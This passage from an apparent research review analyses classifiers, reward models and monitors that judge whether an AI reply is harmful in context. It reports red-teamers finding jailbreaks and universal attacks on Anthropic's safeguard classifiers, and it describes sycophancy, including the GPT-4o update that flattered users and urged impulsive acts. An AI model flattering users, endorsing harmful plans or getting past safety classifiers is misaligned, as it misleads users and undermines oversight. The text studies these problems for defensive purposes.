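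The exchange classifier's rate was less than half the old system's. It also refused less real traffic, so it didn't do better by blocking more. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported spending 27 hours on average to find them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours to find.

These are small numbers, though. Suppose both systems had the same true rate and every query was an independent attempt. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a 24.5% chance of being one of its own. We would expect it to have 3.7 of them, and the chance of two or fewer is

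Σ (k = 0 to 2) C(15, k) · 0.245^k · 0.755^(15−k) ≈ 0.25

A result at least this favorable would therefore occur about a quarter of the time even if the new design were no better. The 95% confidence interval for the new system's rate runs from about 0.05 to about 2 times the old rate. The real uncertainty is larger because queries aren't independent. A tester who is close to succeeding sends many variations of the same attack, and one skilled person can find several vulnerabilities.

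Pooling all three exchange-based systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this favorable to the exchange-based systems would occur about 4.5% of the time, by the same calculation. This is better evidence that something improved, but the later systems also used newer classifiers, and Anthropic had replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards.

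Even if the improvement is real, seeing the prompt may not have caused it. The old system's output classifier was smaller than Haiku, while the new system uses Haiku to read outputs too, which is why it takes 50% more compute. The old system also guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the new one Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the guarded model matters much, since earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. If they are right, the difference in classifier size is more of a problem. A cleaner test would use the same classifier and guarded model throughout and hide the prompt from the classifier in half of the runs.

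The test also provides little evidence about relational harm in the strict sense, which doesn't cover disguised weapon instructions. In these attacks, the prompt helped the classifier interpret the output. "Yes, go ahead" requires a different skill, because its meaning is obvious and the classifier needs the prompt to judge whether the approval is dangerous.

### Reducing the cost

The two-stage cascade makes the classifier cheaper by using a large model only where it might matter. A first classifier, about a third of the size of the second, reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to the second, which decides whether to block. A false alarm at the first stage costs some computing time but doesn't interrupt the user, so Anthropic could set the first threshold low enough to catch nearly all of the attacks in its internal test sets. About 10% of traffic goes to the second stage.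 If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs about

1/3 + 0.10 · 1 ≈ 0.43

per exchange, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The whole system costs 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but newer models and more efficient software would have cut the cost by a factor of three without a cascade.

Testers found vulnerabilities in the cascade at about the same rate as in the single-exchange classifier. None of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. However, with substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the reward program found universal attacks on the cascade, which work on most questions in the subject. The rates in the table therefore reflect how hard it was for the program's participants to break each system, and a better-equipped attacker could do more.

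The production system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, which reads the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W and b are learned, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Claude processes the prompt before writing the response, so its activations reflect both. The probe is therefore an exchange classifier too, although it never receives the text. It also takes very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

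Training the probe raised a problem that affects any classifier that scores unfinished text. The training labels cover whole exchanges, but two exchanges can start with the same harmless sentences and only one of them turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% on the shared opening, where the right answer is "harmless so far". The researchers therefore weighted the error at each token by how strongly the probe suspected harm there:

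w_t ∝ exp(z_t / τ)

In this formula, z_t is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. τ controls how uneven the weights are. This weighting barely penalizes a low score on a harmless opening, even if the exchange later turns harmful, but it heavily penalizes a confident false alarm.

On about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. In the production system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

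Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. We don't know how many of those were harmful, but if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the first published version of the classifiers. Their own rebuild of that design refused only 0.073%, which is a fairer baseline and makes the improvement much smaller.

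The production system clearly uses less compute than the single exchange classifier, about a fortieth as much. It is less clear whether it is harder to break than the cascade. If both had the same true vulnerability rate, testers who sent 198,000 queries to the production system would still find at most one vulnerability almost half the time.

### What the prompt and the response each contribute

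Giving the same classifier different inputs measures the value of each text more directly. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 responses from seven open-weight models to about 6,000 prompts. A judge model labelled responses harmful if they complied with a malicious intent, and only 3.7% did. The researchers fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with responses, then tested each classifier with and without the response. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), for which guessing would score about 0.04, and the precision at a threshold chosen separately for each input.

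| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, both | Precision, prompt only (%) | Precision, both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 46.5 | 64.4 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 45.9 | 61.3 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 7.1 | 74.9 |

All five classifiers did better when they read the response along with the prompt. When they read only the prompt, more than half of their flags were wrong. Llama Guard 3 went from almost useless to the best of the five when it was given the response, perhaps because its developers built it to read both. The prompt-only scores may be too low, though, since none of the classifiers had been trained on prompts alone.

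The prompt alone can't show whether a response is harmful, because models answer the same prompt differently. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, and only 18 of those drew one from all seven. The prompt's original label agreed with the response's label in 50.5% of prompt-response pairs. That figure exaggerates the mismatch, because some source datasets used "malicious" to mean an attempt to override a model's instructions, which isn't always a request for something harmful.

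The classifiers also reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response AUPRC when given only the first 30% of a response. This is useful for stopping harmful text early, but it suggests that they mainly learned to tell compliance from refusal, which is usually clear from the opening words. That skill wouldn't help much when a user asks what time it gets dark, because the answer is short, polite and compliant whether or not the user plans to sink a boat.

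Mishra and colleagues showed what the response adds to the prompt. They didn't test the response alone, so their results don't show what the prompt adds, which is what we need to know for relational harm. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) includes that comparison and shows how it can mislead. In two common safety datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, the prompt alone predicted the response's label with scores of 0.68 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. The scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.55 when the comparison was between safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts. A classifier can therefore seem to benefit from context when it has only learned which subjects tend to get unsafe answers.

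With prompts matched in this way, adding the prompt didn't help. On BeaverTails, four versions of a simple classifier scored 0.59 to 0.62 with the response alone and 0.56 to 0.61 with both texts. The classifier converts the text to a list of numbers, then checks whether that list is closer to the average safe example or the average unsafe one.

A small example shows why such a method could fail even when the prompt is essential. Suppose a drowsy user asks either "Should I drive home?" or "Should I leave the car here?", and a chatbot answers yes or no. "Yes" is harmful after the first question and "no" after the second. If all four combinations are equally common, the prompt alone reveals nothing about harm, and neither does the reply, but the two together reveal everything. Now suppose that a classifier gives the prompt a score f and the reply a score g, and flags the exchange if their sum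 is above a threshold T. To be right every time, it needs

f(drive) + g(yes) > T and f(leave) + g(no) > T

f(drive) + g(no) < T and f(leave) + g(yes) < T

Adding up the first line gives a total above 2T, but adding up the second gives the same four terms with a total below 2T, which is impossible. No classifier of this kind can get all four cases right, however much data it trains on. To do that, a classifier has to learn how the reply bears on the question. Comparing a text with two averages isn't quite the same as adding two scores, but it probably has a similar weakness. Guard models built on language models don't have this limit in principle.

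### Replies that are unsafe only in context

How much the prompt helps also depends on the responses in the test set. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) tested six chatbots on questions they should decline. Adding the question to a small classifier's input raised its F1 score for harmful responses by 2.6 points on average, but the change ranged from a loss of 5.2 points on Claude's responses to a gain of 10.0 on LLaMA-2's. The responses probably repeated enough of the question for the classifier to judge most of them without seeing it.

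DiaSafety, a dataset from Sun and colleagues, has about 11,500 pairs of a message and a reply. In every unsafe pair, the reply looks harmless by itself. A classifier trained on the dataset to identify the type of harm had an overall F1 score of 70.6 when given only the reply and 84.0 when also given the message. Including the message raised the score from 59.2 to 77.2 for replies that ignore a danger to the user's health, and from 48.6 to 66.0 for biased opinions.

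A score of 70.6 without the message is surprisingly high for replies that human readers had judged harmless. The safe and unsafe replies came from Reddit threads, existing datasets and chatbots, and vary in style and topic. The classifier may have learned those differences, in which case 70.6 overstates how well a classifier can detect harm from the reply alone.

Sun and colleagues also tried existing toxicity detectors, which only had to label each reply safe or unsafe. Perspective API and Detoxify accept a single text, so the researchers joined the message and the reply when testing them with context. The table gives F1 scores.

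| Detector | Input | Safe replies | Unsafe replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 53.5 | 48.1 | 50.8 |
| Perspective API | Reply | 70.2 | 11.5 | 40.8 |
| Perspective API | Message and reply | 58.8 | 57.7 | 58.3 |
| Detoxify | Reply | 70.4 | 9.9 | 40.1 |
| Detoxify | Message and reply | 61.7 | 56.9 | 59.3 |
| Detoxify, after training on DiaSafety | Message and reply | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.9 |
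| Classifier trained only on DiaSafety | Message and reply | 86.8 | 84.7 | 85.7 |

The untrained detectors missed nearly all of the unsafe cases when given only the reply. They caught far more when also given the message, but their scores on safe replies fell by about 9 to 11 points. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to toxic language in some of the messages. The detectors were apparently reacting to the message itself, so they could correctly flag a chatbot that agreed with an insult but also wrongly flag one that objected to it. Training on suitable examples raised the scores on both safe and unsafe replies.

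Those detectors are from before 2022, but the dataset is still difficult for newer guards. *AERIC* (2026) tested three on DiaSafety's 1,094 test pairs without training them on the dataset. ShieldGemma had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. Qwen3Guard's streaming version had 0.68 and WildGuard had 0.69. The paper's own monitor, also called AERIC, reached 0.71 or 0.72, depending on which model's activations it read.

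Some of the difficulty may come from differences in policy. For example, DiaSafety counts medical advice from a general chatbot as unsafe, but a guard from 2024 or later could reasonably allow it. The human labellers also agreed only moderately with each other. The guards are small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, so a large model with the same policy as the labellers might do much better. Still, the results give reason to doubt that receiving both a message and a reply is enough for a guard to detect how they relate.

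### When a harmful prompt makes a good reply look harmful

Reading the prompt can also make a classifier flag a good response because the prompt is harmful. Suppose the man with the boat problem announces his plan to sink the boat at night, and the chatbot answers, "Please don't do that. Someone could be asleep on board. The harbor office can make him move it." A classifier that looks for harmful content anywhere in its input would flag the exchange because it contains the man's plan, and might block a reply that could have helped.

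Good replies to bad prompts are common. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) at Microsoft had people rate 1,250 prompts and the responses of GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 on the same four-point severity scale. The response was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of exchanges, equally harmful in 36% and more harmful in 3%. Of the 447 exchanges with equal ratings, 364 were safe answers to safe prompts.

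| Prompt | Less harmful response | Equally harmful | More harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 364 | 32 | 396 |
| Harmful | 763 | 83 | 8 | 854 |

Annotators wrote the prompts to cover every level of severity, so the overall percentages don't describe ordinary traffic. Among responses to harmful prompts, 89% were less harmful than the prompt. In a second test, with 600 public prompts, six models and GPT-5 as the grader, the figure was 87%.

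If a classifier relied so heavily on the prompt that it flagged every exchange with a harmful one, it would catch 109 of the 141 harmful responses, a recall of 77%. But it would also flag 745 of the 1,109 safe responses, a false-positive rate of 67%, and only 13% of its flags would be right. It would miss the 32 harmful responses to safe prompts, though most of these were mild, and all seven of the most severe responses came from harmful prompts. In one of the missed exchanges, the user mentioned that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument, and the model explained how it broke people's fingers. The annotators rated the response 2 for violence on a scale from 0 to 3, though it would be suitable for an encyclopedia.

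The ratings probably miss most endorsements and completed plans. They measure how much sexual, hateful, violent or self-harm content a text contains, so some of the 763 apparent improvements could be replies that endorsed something terrible in mild language.

Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-5 as an automatic grader, with a separate decision for each of four categories of harm. It caught 92% of the harm in prompts but only 48% of the harm in responses. Its precision fell from 82% to 23%, mostly because harmful responses are much rarer, since its false-positive rate was similar at about 4% for prompts and 5% for responses. Of its 233 false alarms on responses, 143 were texts, such as refusals and offers of crisis support, that used words associated with harm. For a classifier that reads the whole exchange, such words in the prompt could also cause false alarms.

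One remedy is to train on safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts, so that the prompt alone can't predict the label. *AERIC* uses this method for one of the three parts of its score:

score = hazard − α · support + β · drift

The hazard part predicts whether harmful text is about to begin. The support part lowers the score when it detects a safe, supportive or calming reply, including a harmless reply to a harmful prompt. The drift part, trained on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt, measures how far the response has moved from the prompt in an unsafe direction. The constants α and β set the weights of the support and drift parts.

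On a set of harmful and harmless advice, adding the support part raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.84. On DiaSafety, the AUC was 0.68 with the hazard part alone, 0.70 with support added, and 0.71 with drift added as well. These gains are small enough that they could be chance, given about 1,100 test pairs. The support part seems to help a lot when the problem is firm but harmless advice, and much less when a short reply depends on the message before it.

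In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that two common training sets label nearly all refusals of harmful prompts as harmless. A guard trained on them can learn to label a response harmless because it is worded like a refusal, regardless of what else it contains.

The opposite error matters more in some products than in others. If Anthropic's classifier blocks Claude's refusal to explain a nerve agent, the user loses little, because Claude wasn't going to answer anyway. But if a companion app blocks a kind and sensible reply to someone who has just mentioned suicide, that person gets an error message when they badly need support.

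## What reward models take from the prompt

A standard reward model r(x,y) takes both the prompt x and the output y as input, but it can still miss relational harm in three ways. Its scores can end up not depending on the prompt, its grading instructions can exclude the context, or its training labels can favor answers that agree with the user. In the last case, the model may reward agreement even when it makes full use of the prompt.

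### Do reward models ignore the prompt?

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted the question from the input to mathematics reward models, which estimate the chance that a worked solution is correct. This generally changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution, and it barely affected which solution scored highest. On four sets of problems, a language model that answered each problem once got 64.4% right on average. When a reward model chose among 16 solutions to each problem, average accuracy was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it.

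Two other experiments in the same paper suggest that reward models do use the question. Pairing a solution with the wrong question changed the scores more than deleting the question did, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most of all. Neither change could affect the scores if the model didn't use the question. Deleting the question probably had a smaller effect because a worked solution repeats most of the problem. If the solution starts with "Ann has 12 apples and gives away 5", the reward model can check the arithmetic without the question, but it can also detect a conflict if the question mentions 40 apples.

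General-purpose reward models, which learn from people's preferences or ratings, depend on the prompt even more clearly. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored each response under its own prompt and under four random ones. In the seven models they list, a response's own prompt gave it the highest score in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. To check whether some prompts raise scores whatever the response, they repeated the test with one stock reply in place of every response. The original prompt then won about 20% of the time, no better than guessing.

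| Change to the input | Math reward models (Xu and colleagues) | General reward models (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski) |
|---|---|---|
| No question, or one generic instruction for all responses | Small change in scores | Correlation with human ratings across prompts falls from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15 |
| A different question | Moderate change | Scores fall by about 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations |
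| Same question with different numbers | Largest change | Not tested |
| Earlier conversation deleted | Not tested | Scores move by about 0.6 to 1.1 standard deviations |

Reward models therefore use the prompt when they have one. But these tests mostly measure whether a response fits its question, and a harmful reply usually does. "Yes, go ahead" fits both the question about the fern and the question about driving home. A reward model that scored only relevance and writing quality would rate it highly in both cases.

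A better test would keep the topic the same and change only the danger. For example, one user could ask whether it's safe to drive home after a cup of coffee, and another could ask the same after taking a cold medicine that left them drowsy. Researchers would then compare the rewards for "yes" and "no" on each question. A reward model that takes into account what the user drank or took should prefer "yes" after the coffee and "no" after the medicine. Neither paper includes a test like this.

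### Why a reward has no fixed level of harm

The driving test compares two replies to the same question because rewards for different questions may not be comparable. Most reward models learn from pairs. A person reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better one, and training adjusts the rewards to predict these choices with the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) )

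Here σ converts the difference to a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Now suppose we add an amount c(x), which depends only on the prompt, to the reward of every response to that prompt. The difference becomes

[ r(x,y₁) + c(x) ] − [ r(x,y₂) + c(x) ] = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)

The added amount cancels, so the new rewards fit every comparison exactly as well as the old ones. In the invented example below, both sets of rewards predict that 88% of people will prefer the better answer to each question.

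| Question | Reply | Rewards A | Rewards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive home while drowsy? | Yes, go ahead | −1 | 5 |
| Drive home while drowsy? | No | 1 | 7 |
| Repot the fern? | Yes, go ahead | 1 | 1 |
| Repot the fern? | No | −1 | −1 |

The dangerous approval scores lower than the harmless one in set A but higher in set B. A developer who used the reward as a safety score and blocked everything below zero would stop the dangerous approval with set A and allow it with set B.

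The missing absolute level in a reward model's scores doesn't matter when a system picks the best of several replies to one prompt, because the ranking stays the same. But the top-ranked reply can still be harmful. If every candidate tells the man with the boat problem what time it gets dark, the reward model picks the best-written one, and its score doesn't reliably show that all of them are bad.

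Actual reward models have this problem to some degree. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold for each of six reward models that kept the top 30% of responses in one half of a dataset. In a second dataset, five of the six thresholds kept 46% to 60% of responses. In that dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but almost none of the variation in human ratings.

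However, when the researchers subtracted each prompt's average score and again kept the top 30% in the first dataset, the selected responses became less helpful by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The original levels must therefore have contained some information about quality, even though pairwise training doesn't require it.

Developers can set the reward's level for each prompt by training on ratings of single responses. If a person rates a response 3 out of 4, adding a prompt-dependent offset c(x) to an accurate prediction increases the error. In one comparison, small reward models trained this way selected responses that people had rated 0.18 points higher than those selected by Bradley-Terry models. Those ratings measured helpfulness, so to set a level for relational harm, developers would need people to rate how harmful each response is in its context.

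### Grading instructions that exclude the context

Some reward models are language models that follow written grading instructions. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained such models to judge responses to very long inputs, up to about 128,000 tokens. Their safety instructions tell the model to assess the response, "not the safety of the context", and to give a score from 0 to 10.

This wording makes sense because a careful summary of a long document shouldn't lose points for any violent or hateful passages in the original.

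The instructions do take some account of the context. They tell the model to check whether the response avoids encouraging dangerous activities, including ones the context suggests, and whether it avoids offensive language and keeps a respectful tone. A grader following these rules could mark down "Good, he deserves it" as a reply to the man who wants to sink his neighbor's boat. "About 7:40" would probably get full marks because it is polite and contains no encouragement or insults. The instructions therefore cover much of endorsement but leave out plan completion. Asking whether the response helps with a harmful aim stated in the context would cover both.

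Better instructions might not be enough for long conversations. Four reward models that Tang and colleagues tested mostly did well at choosing the better of two responses when the input was under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four were less than 50% accurate, which is worse than guessing. Some of those errors were probably answers in the wrong format, but the models also often failed to base their judgments on the context. On the safety questions in the researchers' long-input benchmark, four models scored between 25% and 50% before the new training and between 57% and 61% after it, so they still got about four in ten judgments wrong.

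### When agreement earns a higher reward

A reward model with good instructions and a good memory for the prompt can still learn from its labels that agreement is better than correction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens next. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains the main model to earn higher rewards without moving too far from its original behavior. If the training works perfectly, the probability of each response changes according to

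new probability ∝ old probability · exp( β · r(x,y) )

The constant β controls how strongly the training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, every answer that agrees earns a reward of 1, and every answer that corrects the user earns 0.5. With β = 2, the weights are e² ≈ 7.39 for agreeing and e¹ ≈ 2.72 for correcting. If the model originally agreed half the time, its new rate of agreement is

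0.5 · 7.39 / (0.5 · 7.39 + 0.5 · 2.72) ≈ 0.73

If the model originally agreed 5% of the time, the new rate is about 12.5%. In both cases, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.72, but the rate rises by 23 percentage points in the first case and by less than 8 in the second. If a model almost never accepts a false belief, this kind of training raises the rate only slightly. The offset c(x) doesn't affect these rates because it multiplies both weights by the same number.

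Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, agreement increases exactly when it has a positive covariance with the weight exp(βr) among the original model's responses. When β is small, comparing the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers is enough to predict the direction of the change. When β is large, a few very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose corrections always receive a reward of 0.5, while agreeing answers get 0 nine times in ten and 3 the tenth time, for an average of 0.3. With β = 0.1, a model that starts at 50% agreement agrees slightly less often. With β = 2, agreement rises to 94%, although a developer who checked only average rewards would expect it to fall. Almost all of that 94% comes from the rare answers with a reward of 3.

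The researchers tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

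The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user's mistake on prompts where agreement had earned more reward, and more likely to correct the mistake on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, and it also means reward models favored the correction on most prompts. But the questions were about trivia and common misconceptions, and agreement might earn more or less reward when a user is angry or asks for approval of something dangerous.

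In theory, the remedy is a penalty for agreeing with a false belief:

corrected reward = r(x,y) − λ · A(x,y)

Here A(x,y) is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 otherwise. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.5, a λ of 0.5 makes the two rewards equal, so agreement stays at 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this form, with the right λ, is the smallest change to the trained model that prevents agreement from increasing. The penalty doesn't reduce agreement below the original rate, and it requires the developer to know which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. For harmful plans, the developer would need the same kind of exchange classifier whose weaknesses led to the search for a remedy. The main model might also learn to endorse false beliefs in ways that the detector misses.

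*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem, in which an answer that gives in to the user earns about the same reward as a correct one. By the formula above, training would then not change the rate of agreement. The paper proposes replacing the single reward with several components so that the two answers get different totals.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case of a reward that went wrong in this way. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27 and started restoring the earlier version the next day.

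The update added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a reply. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the buttons.

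Shapira and colleagues suspect that thumbs data is especially risky because the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Someone with a mistaken belief will probably give a higher rating to an answer that shares it. A separate labeller might not hold that belief and would have less reason to reward the answer. The researchers haven't tested this conjecture, but a user who asks whether their sister deserves revenge is clearly a poor judge of the reply.

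Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations of areas such as math, coding and chat performance, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so a model that was too supportive of ordinary users could pass them. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy.

The company had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. All of these can rise when a model becomes more flattering, and the thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, so the test couldn't provide an independent check.

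Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the numbers were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B results are positive.

### Is preference data to blame?

The GPT-4o case fits a popular explanation of sycophancy, that people prefer answers that agree with them and training passes this preference on to the model. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ELEPHANT benchmark, looked for this preference by comparing the preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three public preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, such as "you might consider".

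However, they were no more likely to accept the user's framing, and accepting a questionable premise is the closest of these behaviors to endorsement. The same paper found that models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their answers to open-ended questions, compared with 60% for people, a gap that the study's preference data doesn't explain.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes justified from unjustified agreement. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of test items. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

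| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fits the overall figures, but the last row matters most for relational harm. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers to their own questions, people preferred agreement with invalid moral claims more strongly than agreement with valid factual ones. In Community Alignment, whose designers recruited people from five countries to study differences in values, the preference was slightly reversed. The result seems to depend heavily on who labels the answers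 and what they think their task is.

Shapira and colleagues point out that what a reward model learns also depends on the strength of each preference, not just on which answers win. Suppose 60% of people prefer the agreeing answer in nine out of ten comparisons, and 99% prefer the correction in the tenth. Agreeing answers win 54% of all votes. But a Bradley-Terry model fits the log-odds of agreement winning, which are +0.41 for each of the nine comparisons and −4.60 for the tenth. Their average is slightly negative, so the rewards would favor correction on average. A dataset with a small majority for agreement could therefore train a reward model to favor either agreement or correction.

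Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked at the trained models instead of the data. Most developers publish only a finished model, but three open families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, have public versions from each stage of training. These stages include supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference training. The researchers ran three sycophancy benchmarks at each stage, and the table shows how many percentage points the scores changed during preference training.

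| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| ELEPHANT | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

Sycophancy increased during preference training in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Earlier stages had already produced most of the sycophancy in these models. On ELEPHANT, for example, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% before fine-tuning, 74.5% after fine-tuning, and 73.7% after preference training.

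The study is weaker evidence that human preferences don't cause sycophancy. Larger models that had themselves gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and the small models may have picked up sycophancy by imitating them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this. They also found that the preferred answers in the training data expressed sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones in all three families, judging by the models' internal activations. The preference training in these families used methods that learn directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, so the study doesn't cover a live signal like the thumbs-up button.

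The theory also roughly predicts the mixed signs in the table, since optimization increases agreement where agreement is rewarded more than correction and reduces it where correction is rewarded more. So preference data can make endorsement worse, and probably did in April 2025, but cleaning up that data wouldn't be enough if the model already learns to agree from the example answers.

Replacing human labellers with AI ones might not solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose grading instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. The largest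 effect, an increase of about 7 points across 14 models, came from putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question. Facts about the user can help a model avoid relational harm, but the model can also use them to tell users what they want to hear.

### Does judging the output mean ignoring the prompt?

OpenAI's older refusal training taught the model to refuse prompts that showed harmful intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes its replacement, safe-completion training, which bases the safety judgment on the output rather than the user's intent. The reward penalizes unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and also rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as a safe alternative to what the user asked for.

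Training a model to judge the safety of its answer rather than the user's intent makes sense for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. A toxicologist and a poisoner can send the same prompt, so a model that guesses intent will either refuse the toxicologist or help the poisoner. A model that judges its answer can give both of them general information and leave out the dangerous details. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, which was trained this way, was safer and substantially more helpful than the older o3 on such questions, and that its remaining failures were less severe. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, but controlled experiments also showed improvements.

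It might seem that a reward for safe outputs must repeat the mistake of an output-only classifier. That depends on what the grader reads when it decides how harmful an output is. Consider two simplified rewards:

reward 1 = help(x,y) − harm(y)

reward 2 = help(x,y) − harm(x,y)

Both rewards use the prompt to score helpfulness, but only reward 2 also uses it to score harm. Suppose the man who wants to sink the boat asks when it gets dark. "About 7:40" is fully helpful in the narrow sense, so its help score is 1. A reply that urges him to stop and suggests calling the harbor office gets 0.5 for indirect help, and it does no harm. Under reward 1, "About 7:40" also counts as harmless, so it scores higher, 1 to 0.5. Under reward 2, a grader that recognizes the plan might put the harm of "About 7:40" at 0.8, which lowers its reward to 0.2, below the 0.5 for the reply that urges him to stop.

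Judging the output in its context is also different from judging the user's intent. The drowsy driver has no bad intent, so a filter for malicious users would have nothing to flag in the question. The answer "Yes, go ahead" is still dangerous, and a grader can only detect that by considering what will probably happen if this user follows it.

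## Monitors that read a whole conversation or agent run

In a long conversation, the reply "Yes, go ahead" may be dangerous because of a message about cold medicine forty turns earlier. When an AI agent works through a long task, something it read at step 3 may make step 40 harmful. A monitor that scores the whole conversation or run can receive this earlier context, but it still has to use it well.

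### What a monitor sees, when it scores and what it judges

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by three choices: which part of the trajectory it sees, how often it gives a score, and what question the score answers. The monitor flags a trajectory at

first flag = the smallest t in C for which f(V(τ_t)) ≥ θ

Here τ_t is the trajectory up to message t, V selects the part the monitor reads, C is the set of messages at which the monitor gives a score, f is the score, and θ is the threshold.

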